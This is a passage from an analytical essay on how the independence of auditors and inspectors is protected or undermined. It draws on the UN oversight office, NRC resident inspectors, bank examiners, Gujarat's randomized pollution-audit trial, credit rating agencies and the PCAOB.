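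Still, the Assembly has kept the rule, repeating in April 2025 that the term lasts five years and is not renewable (UN General Assembly, 2025). There is some evidence that the protection works. When Ban Ki-moon became Secretary-General in 2007, he replaced the senior managers he had inherited. The only under-secretary-general he kept was Inga-Britt Ahlenius, the head of the oversight office, because the Assembly had a part in her appointment, according to Transcend Media Service's *UN Falling Apart Under ‘Ban Ki-Who’*.

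### What the resolution left out

The resolution included little about hiring, as GAO pointed out within days. The Secretary-General's bulletin addressed this by giving the office's head power to appoint, promote and dismiss staff. It also gave the staff access to all records, premises and people. Glenn called the bulletin binding and said he was satisfied. But a note at the end lists the paragraphs that came from the Assembly, and those on hiring and access are not among them. The Secretary-General had added them himself, so a later Secretary-General could remove them.

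The reporting rule was also narrower than it looked, because it covered only reports that gave "insight" into the use of resources, and the head of the office decided which ones did. By late 1997 the office had sent the Assembly 39 of its 162 reports. GAO suggested changes, but the first head, the German diplomat Karl Theodor Paschke, said he would keep his criteria. He also refused to show GAO the reports he had not forwarded, so it could not check whether he was withholding anything important. The rule stopped the Secretary-General from suppressing a report but left the head of the office free to do so. In December 2004, when governments badly wanted to read a particular set of the office's reports, the Assembly let any member state see any report on request.

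### Auditors who needed the programme's money

From 1996 the UN ran the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil despite international sanctions and spend the proceeds on food, medicine and other supplies. Iraq sold about $64 billion worth before the programme ended in 2003, and Saddam Hussein's government collected illegal surcharges and kickbacks throughout. In April 2004 the UN set up an Independent Inquiry Committee under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. In January 2005 the committee published 58 audits of the programme by the oversight office.

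The auditors found irregularities in the contracts of the firms that checked Iraq's oil exports and imports, and recommended cutting more than $500 million from compensation awards to be paid from oil money. But GAO (2005) told Congress that they had not examined how the programme's headquarters oversaw the contracts for central and southern Iraq, which accounted for almost $40 billion, or 59 per cent of the proceeds. The auditors thought those contracts were outside their remit because a committee of the Security Council approved them.

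Volcker's committee found that the office had assigned only two to six auditors to the programme. The UN's external auditors recommended twelve for every billion dollars spent, which would have meant more than 160 at the programme's peak in 2000.

The Oil-for-Food Programme paid for its audits from its own budget, which its head, Benon Sevan, controlled. Hiring more auditors would therefore have required money from the people being audited. When the auditors proposed a risk assessment of the division that handled the humanitarian contracts, Sevan's office declined to pay for it, citing financial reasons. UN managers also stopped the auditors from reporting directly to the Security Council. An inquiry later concluded that Sevan had taken nearly $150,000 from Iraqi oil deals, which he denied. The refusal to fund the assessment may have been unrelated, since managers commonly resent paying for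 audits, and an honest manager who thought the assessment a waste of money could have blocked it just as easily.

The office's dependence on outside money went well beyond Iraq. In 1996–97, $6.6 million of its $21.6 million came from outside the UN's regular budget, mostly from bodies that bought its services. A decade later, outside money made up more than 60 per cent of the total. GAO's *United Nations* (2006) found that managers could deny the office access or refuse to pay, and that some high-risk areas had not been examined promptly as a result. A pooled levy would have prevented this by taking the decision to pay away from each manager. The five-year term and the rule on removal didn't help, because managers could keep the auditors out without acting against the head of the office.

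The Volcker inquiry's *Interim Report* (2005) recommended that an independent board review the auditors' budget and staffing. The Assembly responded by creating the Independent Audit Advisory Committee, whose five outside experts began work in 2008. They examine the office's work plan and budget and advise the Assembly on both. The committee controls no funds, and governments can ignore its advice. In 2010 the committee reported that the Assembly had put off its recommendations about the office, including one on how to define "operational independence".

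### Ahlenius and Ban

That definition mattered because Ahlenius and Ban had been quarrelling over it for more than a year. Ahlenius, a former auditor-general of Sweden, had taken over the office in 2005. The agreed chronology in the United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Appleton v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2012) records the quarrel.

In December 2007 the office advertised for a director of investigations. Seventy-three people applied, five of them women. Ahlenius's panel interviewed four and thought only one was qualified, Robert Appleton, a former American federal prosecutor who ran the office's task force on procurement fraud. In November 2008 a review group of senior UN officials declined to endorse him. Its members complained that Ahlenius had not advertised widely, that all four interviewees had the same nationality, and that Ban's policy called for three candidates, including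 a woman. The task force and Appleton's contract both ended at the end of the year.

Ahlenius advertised again in March 2009, the month the Assembly asked Ban to fill the office's vacancies as a priority. Her new panel also recommended only Appleton. The review group wanted her to interview four more people the personnel department had picked. She assessed them on paper, decided none met the requirements, and kept asking Ban to approve her choice. In February 2010 the group told Ban it could not make a recommendation.

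The job was still open when Ahlenius's term ended that July. She left Ban a fifty-page *End of Assignment Report*, which reached the newspapers within days. She wrote that the Secretariat was "in a process of decay" (quoted in Inter Press Service, *U.N.'s Message to Whistleblowers*, 2010). She accused Ban of undercutting her office's independence, blocking her appointments and trying to set up a rival investigation unit.

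UN News' *Ban says constructive criticism welcome as he reviews accusations* (2010) reports that Ban told his senior advisers he had always welcomed criticism but that the leak had broken a bond of trust. It also reports his spokesman's reply that Ahlenius had always had full independence, but that this "does not mean being above the rules that apply to all of us". Angela Kane, the head of management, denied that Ban had tried to create another investigation unit. Some of Ban's top advisers called the attack "patently unfair", according to Lynch (2010) in the *Washington Post*.

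Appleton took the UN to its staff tribunal, and neither side won on every point in the August 2012 judgment. Judge Coral Shaw found that the review group had acted unlawfully. The office had advertised in *The Economist* and *Le Monde*, Ban's policy allowed exceptions to the three-candidate rule, and the group had exceeded its role by judging the candidates itself. She also found that the power to appoint a director had belonged to Ahlenius, who gave it up by referring the choice to the review group and then to Ban. It isn't obvious what else Ahlenius could have done, because the rules called for a panel inside the office to vet such appointments and the office had too few senior staff to form one.

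Ban's side also had a case, because an office that investigates favouritism should not practise it in hiring, and Shaw noticed that the job's requirements seemed tailored to Appleton. An earlier advertisement had asked for twenty years' experience. The one he answered asked for fifteen, at least ten of them as a prosecutor, and he had nineteen, thirteen of them as a prosecutor. But the review group had not objected to those criteria at the time, and Shaw saw no evidence of improper motives behind the recommendation. She called Appleton the "blameless victim" of a dispute between managers and awarded him $30,000 for the distress.

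The UN's investigators went without a permanent director for more than two years, though nobody has shown that Ban was trying to shield anyone. In April 2015 he issued a bulletin reserving all appointments at director level to the Secretary-General, with no exception for the oversight office. An unsuccessful candidate for the director's job in 2016 argued that Ban had no right to fill it. In *Finniss v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2018) the tribunal ruled that whoever delegates a power can take it back at any time. Ahlenius's successors still serve protected five-year terms, but the Secretary-General now picks their chief investigator.

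### The Global Fund's inspector

Appleton next worked for the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, a Geneva organisation that pays for health programmes in poorer countries. In 2010 he became its interim director of investigations under the inspector general, John Parsons, who published his audits. In 2011 press reports about the fraud Parsons had found led Germany and some other donors to suspend payments temporarily.

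On 15 November 2012 the fund's board dismissed Parsons with immediate effect. *Global Fund Board Fires Inspector General* (Kinyanjui, 2012) reports that the board said it had found his performance "unsatisfactory" after a careful review. The board's statement, as quoted by KFF, a health policy organisation, cited an outside peer review of the audit function and a report by the board's audit and ethics committee, and promised full support for an independent inspector's office. The *Financial Times*, in a passage reproduced by the blog Health Care Renewal (2012), gave another explanation, that some directors thought Parsons too outspoken because his public audits drew criticism over relatively small sums.

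His defenders thought the Global Fund had fired him for doing his job too well. In *AHF Blasts Global Fund for "Hatchet Job" In Firing Inspector General* (2012), the AIDS Healthcare Foundation said the board had not welcomed his scrutiny. The Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, later published an account by a member of the audit and ethics committee. The member said that the committee's chair had pressed members to support the dismissal, and that the fund forced him out when he refused.

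Parsons appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which had ruled for Bustani in 2003, and won in 2016. FICSA's *Tips and Information Newsletter* (2016), written by Parsons's lawyer, gives the tribunal's reasons. The committee's chair had orally criticised Parsons's performance at the board meeting without authority, and had a conflict of interest because he was interfering with Parsons's work. The board's press release was also defamatory. Parsons received more than three years' pay and 150,000 Swiss francs. The lawyer quotes a description of this as "total vindication", which is a slight overstatement, because the grounds he reports concern how the board reached its decision and what it published, and an outside review had looked at the audit function.

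Ahlenius criticized Ban more harshly than Parsons ever criticized his board, at least in public, but she served out her term. Ban needed the Assembly's consent to remove her, while the fund's board could dismiss Parsons without anyone else's consent. Ahlenius never got a director of investigations, though, and the man she wanted for the post worked for Parsons.

### The budget cuts of 2025 and 2026

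The UN ran short of cash in 2025, largely because members paid late or not at all, and the United States owed the most. In September Secretary-General António Guterres cut his 2026 budget by 15.1 per cent and abolished 2,681 posts, more than half of them already vacant, according to Inter Press Service's *UN Restructuring May Result in Over 2,600 Staff Reductions in the Secretariat* (2025).

The oversight office took about the same cut as the rest of the UN. The Independent Audit Advisory Committee reviewed a proposal to reduce funding for the office's posts by 15.5 per cent and noted that this was consistent with cuts elsewhere. IDPC's *UN80 reform* (2026) reports that the Assembly's budget resolution largely followed the recommendations of an advisory committee on budget questions, which had endorsed Guterres's plan and added to it. The audit committee confirmed that the office was working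 with less money in its review of the office's peacekeeping budget for July 2026 to June 2027.

Nothing suggests that Guterres singled the office out, and exempting auditors while field staff lost their jobs would have been hard to defend. But an equal cut affected the office differently, because the UN was moving administrative work into new shared centres and shedding experienced people, and mistakes and fraud become more likely during that kind of upheaval. The 1994 resolution told the Secretary-General to bear the office's independence in mind when he proposed its budget, but it set no minimum.

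## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

A resident inspector works for a government agency but has a permanent desk at the inspected site and can walk around it without an appointment. American nuclear plants and the largest American banks both have them. Resident inspectors are much harder to keep out than UN auditors, whom managers could exclude from a programme by declining to pay for the audit. They learn things that visiting inspectors rarely do, but they also have more time to grow fond of the people they inspect.

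### How inspectors moved into the plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, used to send inspectors from regional offices. They spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, and much of that reading records, according to GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* (1983). In 1977 the commissioners decided to station a full-time inspector at every operating plant, and the first twenty moved the following summer. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 sped up the programme. By 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

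The NRC's current manual, *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), assigns two resident inspectors to sites with one or two reactors and three to sites with three. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and listen to plant workers' safety concerns. Inspectors must spend at least fifty hours a year at each site on nights, weekends or holidays, and must avoid a predictable schedule.

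Section 50.70 of the nuclear title of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the plant's owner to give resident inspectors a rent-free private office, which the NRC furnishes. Once residents have passed the usual security and radiation checks, the owner must give them the same immediate access as its regular employees. The owner's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The owner has no right to refuse a particular inspector, whereas Iran can do so under its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

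Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, through annual fees and hourly charges for work such as inspections. A plant therefore pays for its own inspections, but it can't choose its inspector or legally withhold the money, and Congress decides how much the agency may spend. This works much like a pooled levy, though the hourly charges give the industry a steady reason to lobby for fewer inspections.

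### Friends, shares and years at one site

Residents usually live near the plant, so the NRC has rules about their private lives. Under the NRC's *Conduct of Employees* (2025), they may not buy or rent property from the plant's owner, though they may buy a house from one of its workers at the market price. They may join the plant's informal coffee club but not attend company parties, except on official duty. They must consult their managers about a friendship with a plant employee or a spouse's job there. Separate ethics rules bar inspectors, their spouses and their young children from owning shares in companies on a list that includes the owners of nuclear plants. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) has investigated employees who broke the rules on shares.

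The NRC has raised the limit on a resident's time at one plant from three years to five in 1981, seven in the late 1990s and ten in September 2025. In 1983 GAO argued that the agency should encourage residents to move but not force them. When the NRC began sending regional inspectors to live near plants, 17 per cent of its reactor inspectors left in a year, compared with 3.5 per cent the year before. Residents told GAO that they needed one or two years to learn a plant. After that, they began to see patterns in faults that had looked isolated, which led them to deeper problems. Canada had kept two residents at each plant for about twenty years without compulsory moves and reported no loss of objectivity.

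GAO suggested other checks, such as changing a resident's supervisor every three years and sending residents to other plants for two-week stints. The NRC also told supervisors to watch whether inspectors verified what the company said and whether their language about the company had turned defensive or hostile. GAO acknowledged that the agency had only limited ways of testing objectivity, so its failure to find a problem was weak evidence that none existed.

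The 2025 extension was a response to continued difficulty in filling the posts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), the memorandum recording the commissioners' decision. The extension had little to do with new evidence about familiarity. NRC staff believed that existing safeguards would catch any loss of objectivity over the longer stay. A few months earlier, the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) had found that the agency's guidance on the seven-year limit was inconsistent, and concluded that this could contribute to an appearance of conflicts of interest. Residents may now also return to a plant after four years elsewhere, if the regional administrator approves.

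### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The best-known test of the programme came at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio owned by FirstEnergy. The cooling water in its reactor contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel if it leaks out. In 2001 the NRC learned that tubes passing through the lid of a similar reactor had cracked, and asked the most vulnerable plants to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but the agency shelved it when FirstEnergy agreed to stop the reactor on 16 February. In March workers found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the high-pressure water.

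Inspectors had known of warning signs for years, including leaking boric acid and rust that clogged the filters of air monitors inside the reactor building. During the refuelling in 2000, plant staff showed a resident inspector a photograph of rust and boric acid on the reactor lid. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the damage the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island. It found that the NRC had not understood what the signs meant and so had not changed its inspections to look for corrosion.

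Nothing suggests that the residents were protecting the company. They lacked training in this kind of corrosion, and the plant had a good reputation. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about earlier inspections of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million. The residents' unescorted access did not prevent this, because the lid sits inside a building that people rarely enter while the reactor is running, so the NRC relied on the company's account of the lid's condition.

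Managers at headquarters made the decision to delay the shutdown. The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, investigated it and reported on 30 December 2002 that they had strong justification for ordering an early shutdown (CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002)). They had allowed a delay of about six weeks largely because they worried about the cost to FirstEnergy (ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant*). Bell also thought the agency had come to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when it should have acted once it lacked reasonable assurance of safety.

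The chairman, Richard Meserve, called the report "seriously inaccurate and misleading" in a letter published by the NRC (2003). The agency argued that its staff had weighed only the risk of cracked tubes. Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) quotes the agency's position that it would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the hole. That answers the charge that managers knowingly ran an extreme risk, but not the charge that they gave weight to FirstEnergy's finances. GAO later found that the NRC had no guidance for such decisions, and that its risk estimate, though too low, was still above the level it normally accepted.

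Limiting how long residents stayed or how friendly they became with plant staff could not have prevented that decision. The inspector general's independence did matter, because Meserve could attack the report but not stop it. Residents were also useful at Davis-Besse in 2007, when they learned that FirstEnergy had commissioned a study for an insurance claim. The study concluded that the hole could have formed in weeks, much faster than the company had told the NRC.

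### A dismissed commissioner and fewer inspections

On 12 June 2025 Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners who run the NRC, voted for the ten-year limit and called residents the agency's "eyes and ears" (Hanson (2025), *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). President Trump dismissed him the next day in a note that took effect immediately and gave no reason, according to Behr (2025), *White House fires NRC commissioner*. Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since the agency began work in 1975 (Washington Examiner, *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). Trump had appointed him in 2020, and his current term ran to 2029. The law allowed his removal only for cause, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* a court would probably not enforce that restriction.

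Three weeks before the dismissal, Trump had ordered the NRC to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its oversight of reactors. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted for changes that, together with others already under way, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cut by citing the plants' improved performance since 2000. In 2025 the agency had already told inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks in each procedure, rather than aim for more as they had before (Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026)). By 2028 the companies will also run their own security drills while the NRC observes (Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026)).

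The cut has a reasonable defence. Plants still get at least two residents and more than 1,200 hours of inspection a year, according to *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* by NEI, the industry's trade association, and poor performers get more. But an NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. The agency also had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement (GAO's *Nuclear Power*). Hanson's dismissal showed the remaining commissioners that they could lose their posts for opposing the president, though nobody has shown that it caused them to vote for the cut. Residents have kept their civil service protection and their access, but their superiors now ask them to inspect less.

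### Examiners inside the banks

Bank examiners check whether a bank is sound and follows the law. They visit most banks periodically, but teams of examiners have worked year-round inside the largest ones. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own them. Neither depends on annual funding from Congress. The OCC funds itself with fees from the banks it supervises, and the Federal Reserve mainly with interest on the bonds it holds.

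Relying on fees is riskier for a bank regulator than for the NRC, because a bank can switch regulators by changing its legal form. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised savings banks, got 12 to 15 per cent of its income from one of them, Washington Mutual. That bank collapsed in September 2008, and Congress abolished the office two years later.

After the financial crisis William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked the Columbia University professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) drew on interviews with staff, who described habitual deference to the banks, a fear of speaking up and a search for consensus that weakened unwelcome findings. Examiners avoided antagonising the banks because they needed their cooperation to get information. One interviewee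 reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of arriving. This evidence is testimony and does not measure how examiners' decisions changed, but the staff were describing their own workplace and had little reason to exaggerate its faults to a consultant hired by its president.

Beim recommended hiring people who would challenge colleagues, even if some might be difficult. In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with bank compliance experience, and sent her to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Federal Reserve's guidance. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that conclusion and she refused. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

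Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released extracts in September 2014. In one, a supervisor tells her that colleagues have complained about her "sharp elbows". Others concern a deal in which Goldman agreed to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander, which helped Santander look better capitalised. The New York Fed's senior supervisor at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady", but his team was strikingly polite when questioning Goldman about it. The recordings support Beim's account of deference, but they don't establish why Segarra lost her job, because a manager could sincerely have found her judgement or conduct poor.

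No court decided that question either. In April 2014 Judge Ronnie Abrams dismissed Segarra's lawsuit. The law she relied on protects bank examiners who report possible violations of a law or regulation, and the judge ruled that the guidance letter behind Segarra's finding was neither. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. An examiner's protection against being fired is therefore weakest where the rules are vague, which is also where she most needs to use her judgement. The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations about its integrity and said it based personnel decisions on performance. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and that Segarra had applied to work there three times without success.

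### Familiarity, experience and the next job

Few studies examine resident inspectors directly, but researchers have measured the effect of familiarity in other inspections. In *A Tale of Repetition* (2018), Jin and Lee compared restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported between 12.7 and 17.5 per cent more violations than inspectors on their second visit. Some of this gap came from fresh eyes, and some from differences between individual inspectors. Restaurants may also have fixed problems between visits, so the raw figure overstates the effect of familiarity.

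Abbink tested a more direct kind of corruption in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004). Participants in a laboratory game played companies offering bribes and officials who could accept them. When the organisers paired participants with new partners every round, bribes fell by almost half, and the harmful decisions they bought fell by two-thirds. Bribery depends on trust, and strangers have little reason to expect each other to keep a bargain. A laboratory game cannot capture the gradual sympathy that Beim's interviewees described.

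Rotating inspections between agencies also makes a difference. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks, on a schedule the banks don't control. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and colleagues, 2014) used this arrangement to compare the two on the same banks, and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. Banks in states with relatively lenient examiners failed more often. The study linked the leniency partly to concern for the local economy and found no evidence that examiners' hopes of a job in banking explained it.

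Distance between inspectors and the bodies they watch can also do harm. In 1983 the agency supervising savings banks in five southern states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisors resigned. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that savings banks in those states then grew faster, took more risks and failed at greater cost than similar banks elsewhere. The move was unrelated to the banks' condition, so this is good evidence that losing experienced examiners does harm. GAO warned the NRC about the same danger that year.

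The evidence favours rotating individual inspectors but keeping somebody on site. If two residents' terms overlap, one can know the plant while the other sees it afresh. Residents say learning a plant takes one or two years, so a ten-year stay is hard to justify on that basis. The NRC may be right that strict limits on tenure drive good people away, but it could pay them more to move.

The hope of a job with a firm they inspect can also influence inspectors. After an OCC examiner took a job with Riggs Bank, which he had supervised, Senate investigators found that he had advised against formal action over the bank's failure to guard against money laundering. In 2004 Congress barred senior examiners, for one year after leaving government, from working for a bank they had recently supervised. This restriction does not stop former colleagues from helping each other. In 2014 a Goldman employee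 who had been a New York Fed examiner obtained confidential documents from a friend still working there. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator.

Larger studies found less cause for concern about this "revolving door" between regulators and industry. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues studied 336 Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers and 284 civil cases over false accounts. Outcomes were generally tougher when the lawyers later joined private law firms, though there were some signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used thousands of public CVs to trace careers in bank supervision and found that more people left regulators for banking when enforcement was intense.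 If regulators were trading leniency for jobs, more should leave when enforcement was lax, so the finding suggests that banks hire people who understand strict rules. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Shive and Forster found that financial firms became less risky after hiring someone from their regulator.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The effect was strongest in years when those firms were recruiting, and the extra patents were of lower quality, judged by how often later patents cited them.

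Who does the hiring probably explains the difference. A law firm that defends companies wants a lawyer who has beaten them in court, so toughness helps an ambitious official. A company applying for a patent benefits directly from the examiner's generosity. A resident inspector is closer to the patent examiner, because the most obvious future employer is the company being inspected. A long ban on joining that company would remove the worst temptation, and inspectors could still take their knowledge of the rules to other companies in the industry.

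## Who chooses and pays the auditor: Gujarat's factories, American accountants and Meta's Oversight Board

Reactor operators and banks pay fees for their inspections, but a government agency employs the inspectors and decides where to send them. In much of the economy, the company under inspection hires a private firm to audit its accounts or its factory, pays the bill, and decides whether to use the same firm next year. Because the company controls the auditor's next contract, it can influence the auditor without hinting at a future job.

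### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The clearest evidence of the effects of this arrangement comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1995 farmers sued the state government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funds research on development policy. The High Court responded by requiring heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, on top of inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

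*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes safeguards that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The pollution board could strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate and close a plant that submitted no audit. Yet a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, well below the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them. Officials thought the reports were useless and gave them only a cursory review. Industry asked the High Court to scrap the audits because officials did nothing with them.

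For the study, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the pollution board to test an alternative. They randomly chose about half of the 473 plants eligible for this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, for a new system in 2009 and 2010. The rest carried on as before.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. A central pool the researchers had raised for the study paid every auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, enough to cover the sampling and leave a small profit. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the readings by visiting unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants in the same places. In the second year, pay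 also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 93 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the re-checks were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the re-checks. If plants had cut their pollution only as far as the law required, the re-checks would have clustered in that range too. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

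The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. This suggests the new rules changed how auditors behaved rather than simply attracting more honest ones. Some false reporting continued. At the assigned plants, 39 per cent of the soot readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the re-checks.

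Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also widened the gap, and the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' own research network, reports a 28 per cent reduction for air and water pollutants together, which makes the evidence on air pollution seem stronger than it was.

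The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The pollution board's penalties may explain why. According to its files, when inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70 per cent of cases. For pollution up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10 per cent, so plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

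### Which changes mattered

The sample was too small to test the changes one by one, so every plant in the new system got random assignment, the fixed fee and the re-checks together, and the trial can't separate their effects. Duflo and her colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. Without re-checks, an auditor could invent the readings and keep the higher fee, or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the sampling would have good reason to skip it.

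Auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy a year later, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the assigned plants had been falling during 2009, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, while the figures at the other plants stayed flat. The bonus probably made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not introduce it at random, so another change at the same time could have caused the rise.

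The bonus pays auditors more when their readings match a second measurement, so it doesn't tempt them to exaggerate as a bounty for adverse findings would. This works for smoke and waste water because somebody else can measure them again a few days later. Paying a bank examiner like Carmen Segarra for accuracy would be much harder, since nobody could measure whether Goldman Sachs had an adequate policy on conflicts of interest.

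### Gujarat after the trial

The pollution board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012, but they also needed the High Court's consent, and the new system did not start until January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors without any say from the plants or officials, and the plants pay a fixed fee. The re-checks never began. In 2019 officials were still reviewing the reports themselves and had not sent anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable". 3ie guessed that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain why the re-checks were left out.

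Gujarat therefore changed who chooses the auditor and who sets the fee, but left out the part most likely to catch an auditor who makes up numbers. If the researchers are right that the changes depend on one another, the statewide scheme probably works less well than the trial did.

Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but did not adopt it. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules under which auditors are to receive their assignments at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also allow the central government to give auditors binding directions and, after a hearing, to bar them from the work. If an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's is final. These rules reduce the plants' influence over auditors, but they give considerable power to a government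 that may want a particular factory to open.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) also discuss paying AI evaluators from a common fund in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's had the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors, with much larger consequences. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and American regulators relied on their grades to judge how safe banks' and insurers' investments were. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the 1970s the borrowers who issue the debt have mostly paid. Before 2008, a bank that bundled home loans into securities could show a planned deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. The agencies gave their top grade to many securities that soon collapsed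 in value. The conflict of interest was not the only cause, because the agencies' models also underestimated the risk that house prices would fall across the whole country, but Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest it played a part. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, and the gap predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board to assign an agency to each new security of this kind, but the final law ordered only a study, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

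### Inspecting the accountants

Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted such consulting. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, also wanted a rule making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt one.

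Instead the act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to watch the auditors. It sets audit standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, 2026). Companies still hire their own auditors, but the PCAOB checks a sample of the auditors' work, roughly as the engineering colleges did in the Gujarat trial.

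Congress designed the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) so that audit firms wouldn't control it. Only two of its five members may be accountants by profession, and none may take money from an audit firm apart from a fixed pension. Most of its budget comes from a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on the firms it inspects or on a yearly vote in Congress. The SEC appoints the members and approves the budget.

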